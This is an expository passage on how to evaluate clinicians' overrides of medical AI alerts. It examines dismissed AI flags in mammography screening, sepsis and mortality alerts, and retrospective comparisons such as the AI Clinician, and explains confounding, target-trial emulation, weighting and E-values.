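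In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting or a pair of arbitrators settles the doubtful ones. AI can act as an additional reader. If it flags a mammogram, one of the human readers or the consensus meeting looks at the marked spot and either recalls the woman or dismisses the flag. A dismissed flag is an override, and often a well-documented one, because the readers may have recorded their own opinions before they saw the AI's result.

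### Dismissed flags in live screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, the largest study of this kind, which ran at 12 German sites. Of the women screened there between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 had at least one reader who used the AI software. The radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If she called it clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the spot and prompted her to reconsider.

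Radiologists saw 2,233 of these prompts, rejecting 1,156 and accepting 1,077. Accepting a prompt only sent the case on for further discussion. Eventually 541 of these women were recalled, of whom 204 had cancer.

Some of these 204 cancers would probably have been found without the software, although Eisemann and colleagues write that all of them would have been missed. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the software, and the other may have spotted some of the cancers unaided. For the same reason, some women may have been recalled even though a radiologist rejected the software's prompt. It is unknown how many of the 1,156 rejections were mistakes, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

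In two other studies, human readers reviewed AI flags during live screening. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analyses a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read, and that an AI flag sent the case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist was suspicious. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen in which readers took another look whenever the AI flagged a woman whom routine reading had not recalled.

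| | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags that readers had not raised themselves** | 2,233 | 1,886 | 1,345 |
| **Women recalled after the flag** | 541 (24%) | 86 (4.6%) | 55 (4.1%) |
| **Cancers among those recalled** | 204 (38%) | 19 (22%) | 11 (20%) |
| **Flags dismissed** | 1,156 by the radiologist, up to 536 more afterwards | 1,800 | 1,290 |
| **Later cancers after dismissal** | Not yet reported | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |

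According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the ScreenTrustCAD team planned to analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed. No such analysis appears to have been published.

In the trial, the consensus meetings seem to have demanded much stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged only by the AI than one flagged only by a single radiologist. When a single radiologist had raised the flag, the meetings recalled 14.2% of the women (263 of 1,858), and only nine of those recalled (3.4%) had cancer. When the AI alone had raised it, they recalled a third as many women and found twice as many cancers.

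That does not prove that they should have accepted more of the AI's flags. The 22% is an average over the 86 flags that the meetings found most convincing, so it is a poor guide to the chance of cancer in the next most convincing one. The 86 could have included 19 obvious cancers, with hardly any among the remaining 1,800. Only following up the women whose flags were dismissed can show whether more of them had cancer.

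In Aberdeen, the readers recorded why they dismissed each flag. In 53.6% of cases they saw no notable change since the woman's previous mammogram, in 30.2% the marked area looked benign, and in 7.0% it was a calcified blood vessel. These reasons are sensible but not infallible. Four of the 11 cancers that the extra review found had already been through arbitration during routine reading, where a panel looked at the same mammogram and decided not to recall the woman.

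Nearly two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Readers recalled 0.8% of women after these quick reviews and 16.7% after reviews of one to two minutes. The difference probably reflects how doubtful the images were, since an obvious false alarm takes little time to dismiss. Still, three of the 11 cancers were in women whose reviews were quick.

### Following the dismissed women in Britain

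The best evidence on what happens after a dismissal comes from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 45,602 women at two London screening centres. They kept the first reader's decision and replaced the original second reader with Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases as their centre normally would, with the AI's marks visible. The researchers already knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

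The arbitrators' decisions affected nobody's care, and no AI had influenced what happened to the women after their original screen. This avoids a difficulty with live programmes, where recalling a woman changes when doctors find her cancer.

The arbitrators dismissed 2,400 AI flags, 2,307 on women without cancer and 93 on women with it. The original readers had found 13 of the 93 cancers at the time. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. The table divides all the women by what happened to them in the AI arm, with the other rows calculated from the published percentages.

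| Decision with the AI as second reader | Women | Cancers found at the original screen | Cancers found later | Share with any cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | about 1,790 | 325 | 31 | 20% |
| **AI flag dismissed** | 2,400 | 13 | 80 | 3.9% |
| **Flag from the first reader alone dismissed** | about 1,580 | 11 | 13 | 1.5% |
| **No flag from either** | about 39,830 | 3 | 247 | 0.6% |

Of the 2,400 women whose AI flag was dismissed, 80 (3.3%) later had a cancer diagnosed, compared with 247 of the 39,830 women with no flag (0.6%). If both groups had been at the same risk, about 15 of the women with a dismissed flag would have had a later cancer, about 65 fewer than the actual number.

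Some excess of later cancers after a dismissed flag is normal, even when a person raised the flag. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study without AI, found that women were more likely to develop cancer later if a consensus meeting had discussed and dismissed their mammograms than if both readers had passed them. But in the London data, the share of women with any cancer was more than twice as high after a dismissed AI flag as after a dismissed flag from the first reader alone.

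The excess shows that the AI's flags contained information about later cancers. The published figures also allow a rough test of whether the arbitrators used that information.

| AI flags on women who had | Flags | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| **A cancer that the original readers found** | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| **A cancer that came to light later** | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| **No cancer within 39 months** | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

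The arbitrators were very good at keeping the AI's flags on cancers that human readers had found before. Their overrides also made the AI arm far more specific, but the arbitrators dismissed flags on cancers diagnosed later at the same rate as false alarms.

This is a harsh test, because readers at the same two centres had already failed to act on almost all the cancers in the middle row. The AI was also supposed to help most with this group. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together flagged 32% of interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%.

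A programme that repeats this calculation should check its cancer records first. Both London centres had fewer interval cancers on file than national figures implied, so a centre that relied on its own files would have undercounted the cancers that followed its dismissals. Warren and colleagues added cases from other years to make up the shortfall. They also replaced most of the women who had no follow-up mammogram.

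### Whether anyone could have seen the cancer

A clinician may be right to dismiss an AI flag even if the woman later develops cancer, because the tumour may not have existed yet or may have been invisible. In the Dutch data of *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, reviewers judged that readers should have caught 345 of 1,446 interval cancers (24%) at the previous screen. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists classed 31% of 119 Swiss interval cancers as potentially missed and saw nothing abnormal in the rest. Hindsight may have inflated both shares.

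The AI may also have flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong place on her mammogram. Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the site of the cancer in 84 of the 93 dismissed cases. In 36 of them, the AI had marked only healthy tissue. In 20 others, it had marked the cancer but also something else, which may have made the correct mark less believable. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a similar proportion of misplaced marks. The AI in that study scored 27 interval cancers high enough for its marks to be checked, and it had marked the wrong site in 11.

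A reader who dismisses a mark on healthy tissue has judged that mark correctly, even if a tumour later appears elsewhere in the breast. Recalling the woman might still have helped, because the extra tests could have found the tumour by luck, but the AI would deserve little credit for that. A programme should therefore store the position of every mark along with the flag.

Previous mammograms complicate matters further. Google's AI did not use them, which should have given the arbitrators an advantage. Yet 75% of the 93 women with wrongly dismissed flags had a previous mammogram available, compared with about half of all women in the AI arm who went to arbitration. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have been reassured when the breast looked unchanged. If so, the commonest reason for dismissal in Aberdeen is also one that can mislead. (Women with earlier mammograms may differ in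 other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

The later-cancer rate also depends on how readily the software flags examinations. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports how many cancers fall above various cut-offs. If the software flagged the top 1% of examinations, about 2.3% of the flags on women without a screen-detected cancer would have preceded an interval cancer. If it flagged the top 10%, the figure would be 0.7%. Readers who dismissed all of those flags would have a later-cancer rate about three times as high at the 1% cut-off as at the 10% cut-off, which would make them look more careless even though they read the examinations in the same way.

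Longer follow-up makes dismissals of AI flags look worse. *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026), from the radiologists' society RSNA, describes a Swedish study in which AI systems gave high scores to up to 19.7% of women with cancer six years before their diagnosis, and to up to 39.3% two years before. At the same cut-off, 10% of women without cancer also received high scores. Chance alone would therefore produce about half of the six-year figure, and it would be unfair to blame a reader for dismissing such a flag.

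### Unequal follow-up

In a live programme, the problem of selective outcomes recurs because women whose flags readers accept have further tests within weeks, while women whose flags they dismiss wait for symptoms or the next invitation. The 20% yield among the women recalled in Aberdeen therefore cannot be compared directly with a later-cancer rate among the 1,290 women whose flags were dismissed. The yield counts cancers found by further tests, whereas the later-cancer rate would count only those that caused symptoms or were found at the next screen. That rate would miss some cancers present at the time of the original screen and include some that began afterwards.

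The difference matters most for cancers that would never have caused harm. Suppose a woman has a tiny lesion that will not grow. If the readers accept the AI's flag and a biopsy confirms the lesion, the case counts as a success for the AI, even though she may then have surgery she does not need. If they dismiss the flag and the lesion is never diagnosed, the case counts as a correct dismissal.

PRAIM gives reason to take the risk of overdiagnosis seriously. Of the 204 cancers that followed accepted prompts, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, meaning abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so, compared with 17% of cancers in the group without AI. After adjustment for which readers used the software and what it predicted, AI support was associated with one extra cancer per 1,000 women, of which about 0.6 was carcinoma in situ. The rise in invasive cancers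 was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Some of the in-situ lesions would have become invasive by the next screening round, and finding those early is a benefit. Eisemann and colleagues point out that rejected prompts could help to show how many, because the women whose prompts were rejected were not treated at the time.

Interval cancers are a better measure of harm than all later cancers combined. They have usually caused symptoms and tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. In the London data, about 8% of interval cancers were in situ, compared with 23% of cancers found at the next round. The 28 interval cancers after dismissed flags should therefore be given more weight than the 52 found at the next round.

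Counting interval cancers among everyone screened, regardless of how clinicians handled any AI flags, removes the unequal follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) did this in MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 according to HealthDay, so the result is compatible with anything from a sizeable reduction to a modest increase. The trial measured the effect of access to AI, so even a clear reduction would not have shown whether dismissing its flags helped or harmed patients.

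### The cost of accepting more flags

Correct dismissals spare women anxiety and unnecessary tests. If the London arbitrators had accepted all 2,400 of the flags they dismissed, they would have recalled 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without it, or about 25 women without cancer for each woman with it. Dismissing all these flags was therefore better than accepting them all, unless a delayed diagnosis is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. Counting only the 48 cancers that the AI is known to have marked correctly raises that threshold to about 49 times.

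Most needless recalls end without a biopsy. In the AI group of PRAIM, about 12% of the recalled women without cancer had a biopsy. At that rate, the London dismissals would have spared about 270 women a needless biopsy.

The Swedish consensus meetings accepted a ratio similar to 25 to one when one radiologist alone had raised the flag, recalling 254 women without cancer to find nine with it, or 28 for each cancer found. That ratio rests on only nine cancers and leaves out any that appeared later. Even so, a programme that recalls women on those terms when a radiologist raises the flag would need a reason not to do so when the AI raises it.

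The arbitrators would not have to accept every flag, which in Aberdeen would have raised the recall rate from 4.5% to about 17%. They could look for the dismissed flags where overturning the dismissal would help most, such as those with a single mark in one place. The London figures do not show how many false alarms were of this kind, so the ratio for these flags could be much better than 25 to one, or no better.

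## Comparing patients whose AI alerts were and were not followed

A hospital with a sepsis alert can sort patients by whether their doctors followed it and count the deaths in each group. This can give an apparent answer within weeks, whereas a breast-screening programme waits two or three years to learn whether a dismissed flag mattered. Much of the comparison's appeal is that it needs no expert reviewers and no extra work on the ward. But doctors do not choose at random which alerts to override, so the two groups differ before anyone treats them.

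Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert. Of these, 680 are moderately ill, with a 5% risk of death, and 320 are very ill, with a 30% risk. Whether doctors follow or override an alert has no effect on the patient's outcome. They override 400 alerts, and the table shows two ways those overrides could be divided between the moderately ill and the very ill.

| Doctors mostly override alerts on | Followed | Deaths | Overridden | Deaths |
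|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very ill patients** | 480 moderately ill, 120 very ill | 60 of 600 (10%) | 200 moderately ill, 200 very ill | 70 of 400 (17.5%) |
| **Moderately ill patients** | 320 moderately ill, 280 very ill | 100 of 600 (16.7%) | 360 moderately ill, 40 very ill | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |

In both rows 130 patients die. Yet overriding appears to kill patients in the first row and to save them in the second.

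Either pattern could occur on a real ward. A doctor may attribute a woman's low blood pressure to her heart failure and dismiss the sepsis alert, and she is more likely to die whether or not the alert was useful. Another doctor may dismiss an alert for a feverish 25-year-old who is sitting up and eating lunch, and he will probably recover. This is confounding by severity, which also made the death rates of patients with rejected clot flags hard to interpret.

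### The TREWS sepsis alerts

Adams and colleagues published the best-known comparison of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They studied TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which scans electronic records at five Johns Hopkins hospitals for signs of sepsis. A doctor can open an alert, look at the evidence and enter whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. Of the 590,736 patients the system monitored, they analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics.

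| | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor confirmed the alert within three hours** | 4,220 | 14.6% |
| **Doctor did not** | 2,657 | 19.2% |

The gap in mortality was 4.6 percentage points. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that it was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) after adjustment for how the patients presented and how ill they were. If overrides caused this adjusted gap, their effect would be +0.033, or about 88 extra deaths among the 2,657 patients.

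Adams and colleagues relied on natural variation in how quickly doctors responded to alerts, without randomising anyone. For example, two similar patients trigger the same alert, and one doctor answers it at once while another is busy. If such differences come from the doctors and not from the patients, the patients whose alerts were answered late can serve as a comparison group without anyone withholding alerts.

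Usage data from the same hospitals partly support this. Whether a doctor answered an alert within three hours depended mostly on the doctor. Doctors in the emergency department were about 22% more likely to do so, as were doctors who had recently used the tool. The only patient characteristic that made a clear difference was being over 70.

Patients' characteristics influenced doctors' answers much more than they influenced how quickly doctors answered. Among septic patients who received a substantial course of antibiotics, doctors more often dismissed alerts for those who were younger, lacked the typical symptoms or had the most severe acute illness. Youth lowers the risk of death and severe illness raises it, so both patterns in the table above were present at once. The argument from natural variation is therefore stronger for slow answers than for dismissals, but only dismissals are overrides.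 Even for slow answers, the variation is not as close to random as when a rota or queue decides which clinician a patient sees (quasi-random assignment). For example, ward doctors were slower to answer, and patients who develop sepsis on a ward are usually there because they already have another health problem.

### What the TREWS comparison leaves out

The group of 2,657 mixes alerts that doctors dismissed, confirmed late or never answered. Only the dismissals are overrides, because a doctor who confirms an alert late still agrees with it, and an unanswered alert records no judgement. In a related sample of 3,775 septic patients from these hospitals, 740 alerts had no answer within three hours. Doctors confirmed about 71% of the alerts they answered on septic patients, so they would have dismissed roughly 880 of the other 3,035. On those figures, only a little over half of the 2,657 were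 overrides.

The doctor's entry also does not show what she did. She can dismiss the alert and still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia, or confirm it and then wait for a laboratory result.

More importantly, the comparison includes only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so it leaves out every case in which a doctor correctly dismissed a false alarm. The usage data, which cover April 2018 to March 2020 and count answers given at any time, show how many such cases there were. The second row is calculated from the published totals.

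| Doctor's answer | Patient later classed as septic | Patient not classed as septic |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed** | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| **Dismissed** | about 2,230 | about 15,370 |

About seven in eight of the alerts that clinicians dismissed were for patients who did not have sepsis by the hospitals' criteria. Half of the alerts they confirmed were also for patients without sepsis, and some of these patients probably received unnecessary antibiotics because the AI and the clinician were both wrong.

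If the 3.3 points were a true effect and applied to every dismissal of a septic patient, those 2,230 dismissals would have caused about 74 deaths. That is 0.4 points across all 17,600 dismissals, an eighth of the published figure, before counting any benefit to the 15,370 patients who avoided treatment for a disease they did not have. Needless treatment would have to kill about one in 200 of those patients for the dismissals to have prevented as many deaths as they caused, which seems unlikely. But needless antibiotics also cause allergic reactions and promote antibiotic resistance, and the TREWS comparison includes no needlessly treated patients, so it cannot be used to measure those harms.

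Whether a patient was included also depended on treatment that doctors gave after the alert, and the response to the alert can affect that treatment. If a doctor dismissed an alert and the patient died before receiving the treatment or recovered without it, the patient would be left out of the comparison. A proper comparison would include both kinds of patient, because excluding the early deaths makes dismissals look safer than they were and excluding the recoveries makes them look more dangerous.

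### Later evaluations of the same system

Bayesian Health now sells a successor to TREWS. Citing the 2022 study, Bayesian Health (2026) announced in May that sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians act on its alerts in time. Cleveland Clinic (2025), which has invested in the company, likewise credits the software and its high adoption with an 18% relative reduction in mortality. The study was a prospective multisite cohort study, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes it as a trial that showed reduced mortality. The review quoted earlier is more careful, calling the result an association and noting that confounding may remain because clinicians' responses were not randomised.

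Newer data mostly concern detection. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic's Fairview Hospital, the software monitored more than 3,330 patients in 2024 and early 2025. It produced a tenth as many false alarms as the hospital's older rule-based alerts and identified 46% more cases. Seven times as many patients had an alert before they received antibiotics. The clinic's announcement gives no death rates from the pilot.

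The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the software in April 2026. The FDA's summary (2026) covers 7,732 hospital visits, 233 of them by patients with sepsis. The software flagged 185 of the 233 (79.4%) within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, short of the target set in advance. It also flagged 784 visits by patients without sepsis. A patient could have several flags, and of the 1,895 flags in total, 221 (11.7%) were right. A doctor who dismissed every flag would have been right 88% of the time but would have ignored every case of sepsis that the software found.

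Only one of the newer claims concerns deaths. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), a chief medical officer at MemorialCare, which uses the software, reports that mortality fell by 3.6 percentage points "when providers engage with the Bayesian flag". This is close to the 3.3 points from Johns Hopkins. The tool might have produced the same benefit in both places, but two comparisons with the same flaw would also be expected to give similar results. He also puts adoption in the emergency department at 90%, so the comparison patients there would come from the remaining 10% of flags. As doctors leave fewer flags unanswered, the cases in which they do so become more unusual, which makes the comparison less reliable.

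### Doctors' responses to a mortality alert

Patients whose alerts are overridden can also be the healthier group. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, studied an alert for hospitalists, the doctors who look after patients on the wards. A deep-learning model identified inpatients at high risk of dying and prompted a conversation about the goals of their care. Doctors could record whether they agreed. Of the 1,830 responses collected between December 2020 and December 2024, 15.7% (about 287) were disagreements. Doctors disagreed more often about younger and less severely ill patients, and about patients with certain diagnoses such as COVID-19. A simple comparison of deaths would therefore tend to make disagreeing look protective.

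Saleska and colleagues asked instead whether the doctors' answers improved the prediction of death within 30 days. They compared two ways of narrowing the list of high-risk patients. One kept only patients for whom the doctor agreed with the alert, and the other raised the model's threshold from 25% to 50%. Both had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the doctors answered yes or no, an AUC in this range means they agreed with the alert only 10 to 14 percentage points more often for patients who died than for patients who lived. Using the doctors' answers caught more of the patients who later died than raising the threshold did, but was less accurate overall.

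That is a small gain from the doctors' judgement, but they disagreed with too few alerts to raise the AUC much, however well they chose. For example, if 30% of the flagged patients died, the AUC would have reached only 0.61 even if all 287 patients the doctors disagreed about had survived, because the 84% of alerts they accepted would still have included many survivors.

Using deaths to judge the doctors' answers is a more fundamental problem because the answers may affect when patients die. When doctors agreed with the alert, their patients were much more likely to have a documented conversation about goals of care, a referral to palliative care or a change of code status, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation. A patient who agrees to forgo resuscitation may die within 30 days when he would otherwise have lived a few weeks longer, and his death then counts as evidence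 that the doctor was right to agree with the alert. Mortality is also a doubtful measure of harm here because he may have died the way he wanted.

### When doctors happen to match an AI

In a related approach, researchers use old records to ask an AI what it would have done, then compare patients whose doctors happened to do the same with patients whose doctors did something else. These disagreements are not overrides, because the doctors never saw the AI's advice, but people often cite the results as evidence of how much overriding such an AI would harm patients.

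The most famous example is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Its developers used reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns which sequences of actions lead to good results. The software learned from past treatment decisions in intensive care how to dose intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the AI's. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* told the public that a patient "had a reduced chance of survival" when the doctor's decision differed from the AI's, and that the AI matched or beat the doctors 98% of the time.

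An AI with no medical knowledge could produce the same mortality pattern. Suppose 800 patients are moderately ill, receive a medium dose and die at a rate of 10%. Another 200 are in deep shock, receive a high dose because nothing less keeps their blood pressure up, and die at a rate of 50%. A program that recommends the medium dose for everyone would agree with the doctors on the first 800 patients and disagree on the other 200, so mortality would be 10% where the treatment matched its advice and 50% where it didn't. The AI Clinician was much less crude, since it used 48 variables to tell patients apart, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale wherever two patients look alike in the record and the doctor at the bedside can see that one is sicker.

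In January 2019, three of the AI Clinician's five authors joined other specialists in publishing *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which aims to make learning from patient records safer and warns that AI is no panacea. Jeter and colleagues (2019) then challenged the AI Clinician directly in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They complained that such projects were so complex, and their data sets so large, that researchers had been able to make their case largely uncontested. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues is a reason to take the objections seriously, since its AI, like the AI Clinician, looked better than doctors on old records, but it did not look better on the cases that experts scored.

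The stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) shows how easily an apparent gain can disappear. Kihun Rhee, who works at a South Korean medical AI company, trained software on a national registry to choose among six combinations of drugs that prevent further strokes. Rhee then used a model to estimate how patients would have fared under the AI's choices and under the doctors'. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients.

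The score came mainly from each patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead), with each step worth 0.167 points. Because disability at three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity, Rhee predicted each patient's outcome from facts known before treatment and scored only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The predictions explained about 70% of the variation in outcomes.

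| What the score measured | AI's apparent gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Disability at three months** | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| **The same, with a penalty for worsening in the first three days** | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| **Disability beyond what was predicted** | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| **Disability and early worsening beyond what was predicted** | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| **Disability at one year** | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
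| **Disability at one year beyond what was predicted** | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Even the +0.0101 was only 6% of one step on the disability scale. Rhee concludes that the original score had counted severity as treatment benefit. That explanation is probably broadly right, but it is incomplete. The AI's choices and the doctors' are scored on the same patients, so subtracting a prediction made before treatment should lower both averages equally and leave the difference unchanged. Since the difference did change, either the software learned different choices from the new score or the evaluation had never properly separated severity from treatment. Either way, the original gain was too unstable to support a claim that doctors should have followed the AI.

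Across the study's 20 hospitals, those whose doctors agreed less with the AI initially seemed to have more to gain from it (a correlation of −0.50), but the correlation was only −0.03 with the severity-adjusted score. A health system that sent help to the hospitals whose doctors disagreed most often with the AI would therefore have been acting on noise or on differences in case mix. Also, 57% of the disagreements were about whether to add a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, which is probably not the decision most people would have in mind when they think of doctors overriding AI.

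### Repairs and their assumptions

The simplest way to make such comparisons fairer is adjustment, which means comparing similar patients. In the first row of the opening example, 5% of moderately ill patients and 30% of very ill patients die whether or not the doctor overrides, so comparing outcomes within each severity group removes the 7.5-point gap. A statistical model can adjust for many patient characteristics at once.

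Adjustment works only if the record contains everything that affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. This condition is particularly hard to meet for overrides, because the reason for an override, such as a red eye seen on a video call, is often missing from the record. Two patients may match on every recorded item and still differ in whatever made the doctor override the alert.

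The adjustment must also use only facts from before the decision. If a doctor overrides an alert and the patient's kidneys fail the next day as a result, comparing that patient only with others in kidney failure would hide the harm.

Weighting can also make the two groups comparable. To estimate the override effect, an analyst gives each patient whose alert was followed a weight, chosen so that the followed group resembles the overridden one. In the example, half of the 400 overridden patients are moderately ill and half are very ill, so each of the 120 very ill patients whose alert was followed counts as 1.67 patients, and each of the 480 moderately ill ones counts as 0.42. The reweighted group has 70 deaths in 400, or 17.5%. This is the same rate as among overridden patients, so the estimated override effect is correctly zero.

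This comparison needs the same complete record, and both groups must include every kind of patient. If doctors always override the alert for patients in hospice care, there are no similar patients whose alerts were followed, and the analyst has to leave the hospice patients out. If such matches exist but are rare, a few patients get very large weights. In one of Rhee's checks, only 9,900 of 44,974 stroke patients had between a 10% and a 90% chance of getting the treatment being compared. One method estimates the value of the AI's choices by weighting the patients whose actual treatment matched them. It left an effective sample of 0.21%, or about one patient in 500. The AI Clinician's estimated survival gains came from a version of that method.

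Later adjustment or weighting cannot remove some errors in patient selection and timing. An analyst can avoid many of them by imitating a *target trial*: she writes down the randomised trial she would run if she could, then copies its rules as closely as the records allow. For a sepsis alert, the trial would enrol each patient when a doctor opens the alert, if treatment has not already begun. One arm would start treatment within three hours, and the other would wait until a further sign of infection appeared. The analyst would count deaths in or out of hospital over the next 30 days. She would leave out unopened alerts, include correctly dismissed ones, and not drop any patient because of treatment given later.

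The design also starts follow-up at the same point for everyone, known as a common time zero. Without it, a three-hour window for confirming alerts can make death rates differ even if confirmation has no effect. Suppose 1,000 patients have an alert and 10 die before a doctor has had time to respond. Doctors confirm 600 of the remaining alerts within three hours and do not confirm the other 390, and 10% of patients in each group die later. The confirmed group has 60 deaths among 600 patients, or 10%. The unconfirmed group has 39 later deaths plus the 10 early ones, or 49 deaths among 400 patients (12.3%). The rates differ because patients had to live long enough for a doctor to confirm their alert to be counted in the confirmed group.

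Starting the count at three hours, and including only patients still alive then, would remove that difference, but the study could no longer detect harm in the first three hours. To keep those hours, an analyst can place a copy of each patient in both arms and remove a copy once the patient's actual treatment departs from that arm's rule. The analyst must then weight the remaining copies, which again assumes that the record contains the reasons for the departure.

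Time zero is harder to set when the doctor was already worried. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a different and widely used alert, which reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If an alert arrives after the doctor has begun to act, she will seem to have followed it, and her own quick diagnosis will be credited to the alert. A fair comparison would leave out patients whose doctor had ordered cultures or antibiotics before the alert, assuming that those orders mark when suspicion began.

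A perfect imitation still does not randomise anyone. The remaining option is to work out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. The usual measure is the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

**E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).**

The E-value is about the smallest risk ratio that would have to link a hidden factor to both the decision and the outcome for that factor to explain the whole result, though one link can be weaker if the other is stronger. In the adjusted TREWS analysis, prompt confirmation was associated with an 18.7% relative reduction in the risk of death, so the risk without it was 1/0.813, or 1.23, times as high. This gives an E-value of 1.76, or 1.44 at the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect.

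A difference between the patients in the two groups could explain the whole adjusted difference in risk of death. Suppose that patients who have agreed with their doctors to limit treatment make up 20% of the unconfirmed group and 10% of the confirmed group, that their risk of death is four times that of other patients, and that the adjustment did not capture this. If other patients' risk is set at 1, the average risk would be 1.6 in the unconfirmed group and 1.3 in the confirmed group. The unconfirmed group's risk would then be 1.23 times as high, enough to explain the whole adjusted difference. Nothing in the published figures shows that this happened, but a hospital with its own alerts could check by reading a sample of charts from each group.

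A large E-value can also mislead. Rhee calculated one of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101 that later shrank to +0.0025, and takes this as a sign that E-values miss confounding built into the outcome score. But Rhee used an unusual conversion, dividing the gain by its standard error before turning it into a risk ratio. This turned a gain worth 6% of one step in disability into a risk ratio above nine, and a more precise estimate of the same gain would have produced an even larger ratio. The 18.37 therefore measured statistical precision, not how much hidden confounding it would take to explain away the gain.

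## Natural experiments that isolate the clinician's discretion

A natural experiment can help when doctors' reasons for overriding are missing from the record. If a rota assigns patients to doctors, and some doctors override more readily than others, then whether a recommendation is overridden depends partly on chance. The patients of both kinds of doctor should be equally ill on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Economists have used this quasi-random assignment to study doctors and judges whose decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

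### A patient sent home untested

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with nausea and a mild squeezing in her chest. Software rates her risk of a heart attack as high and recommends a test. The doctor thinks she has acid reflux and sends her home without it. This is the simplest case of selective outcomes, because she never gets the test that could have shown who was right.

Results from the patients the doctor tested cannot show what testing the others would have found. Suppose the software gives 200 patients the same high risk, and the doctor tests the 100 who look ill and finds 40 blocked arteries. The other 100 may have only five blockages between them if she can tell from patients' looks who is likely to have one, or about 40 if their looks told her nothing, and her records would be the same either way.

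*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the person who decides which outcomes are observed may also know things the algorithm does not. If so, the paper can only give a range for the algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, it has to assume that tested and untested patients with the same record would have had similar results. That assumption is false if doctors are good at judging whom to test.

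### Heart-attack testing

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery in about 3% of visits, with a stress test or by threading an instrument into the arteries. About 15% of the tests led to a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

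They trained an algorithm on three quarters of the patients to predict the result of a test from 16,405 facts available at triage, then studied its predictions for the remaining quarter. They built the algorithm from old records, after the doctors had made their decisions, so the study measures disagreements with the algorithm rather than overrides of it. A doctor who had seen a high-risk warning might have ordered the test.

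For the patients whom doctors tested, the results show whether the test was worthwhile. In the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life saved, and testing the highest-risk fifth cost about $46,000. At a threshold of $150,000 per year of life saved, 62% of the tests were not worth doing.

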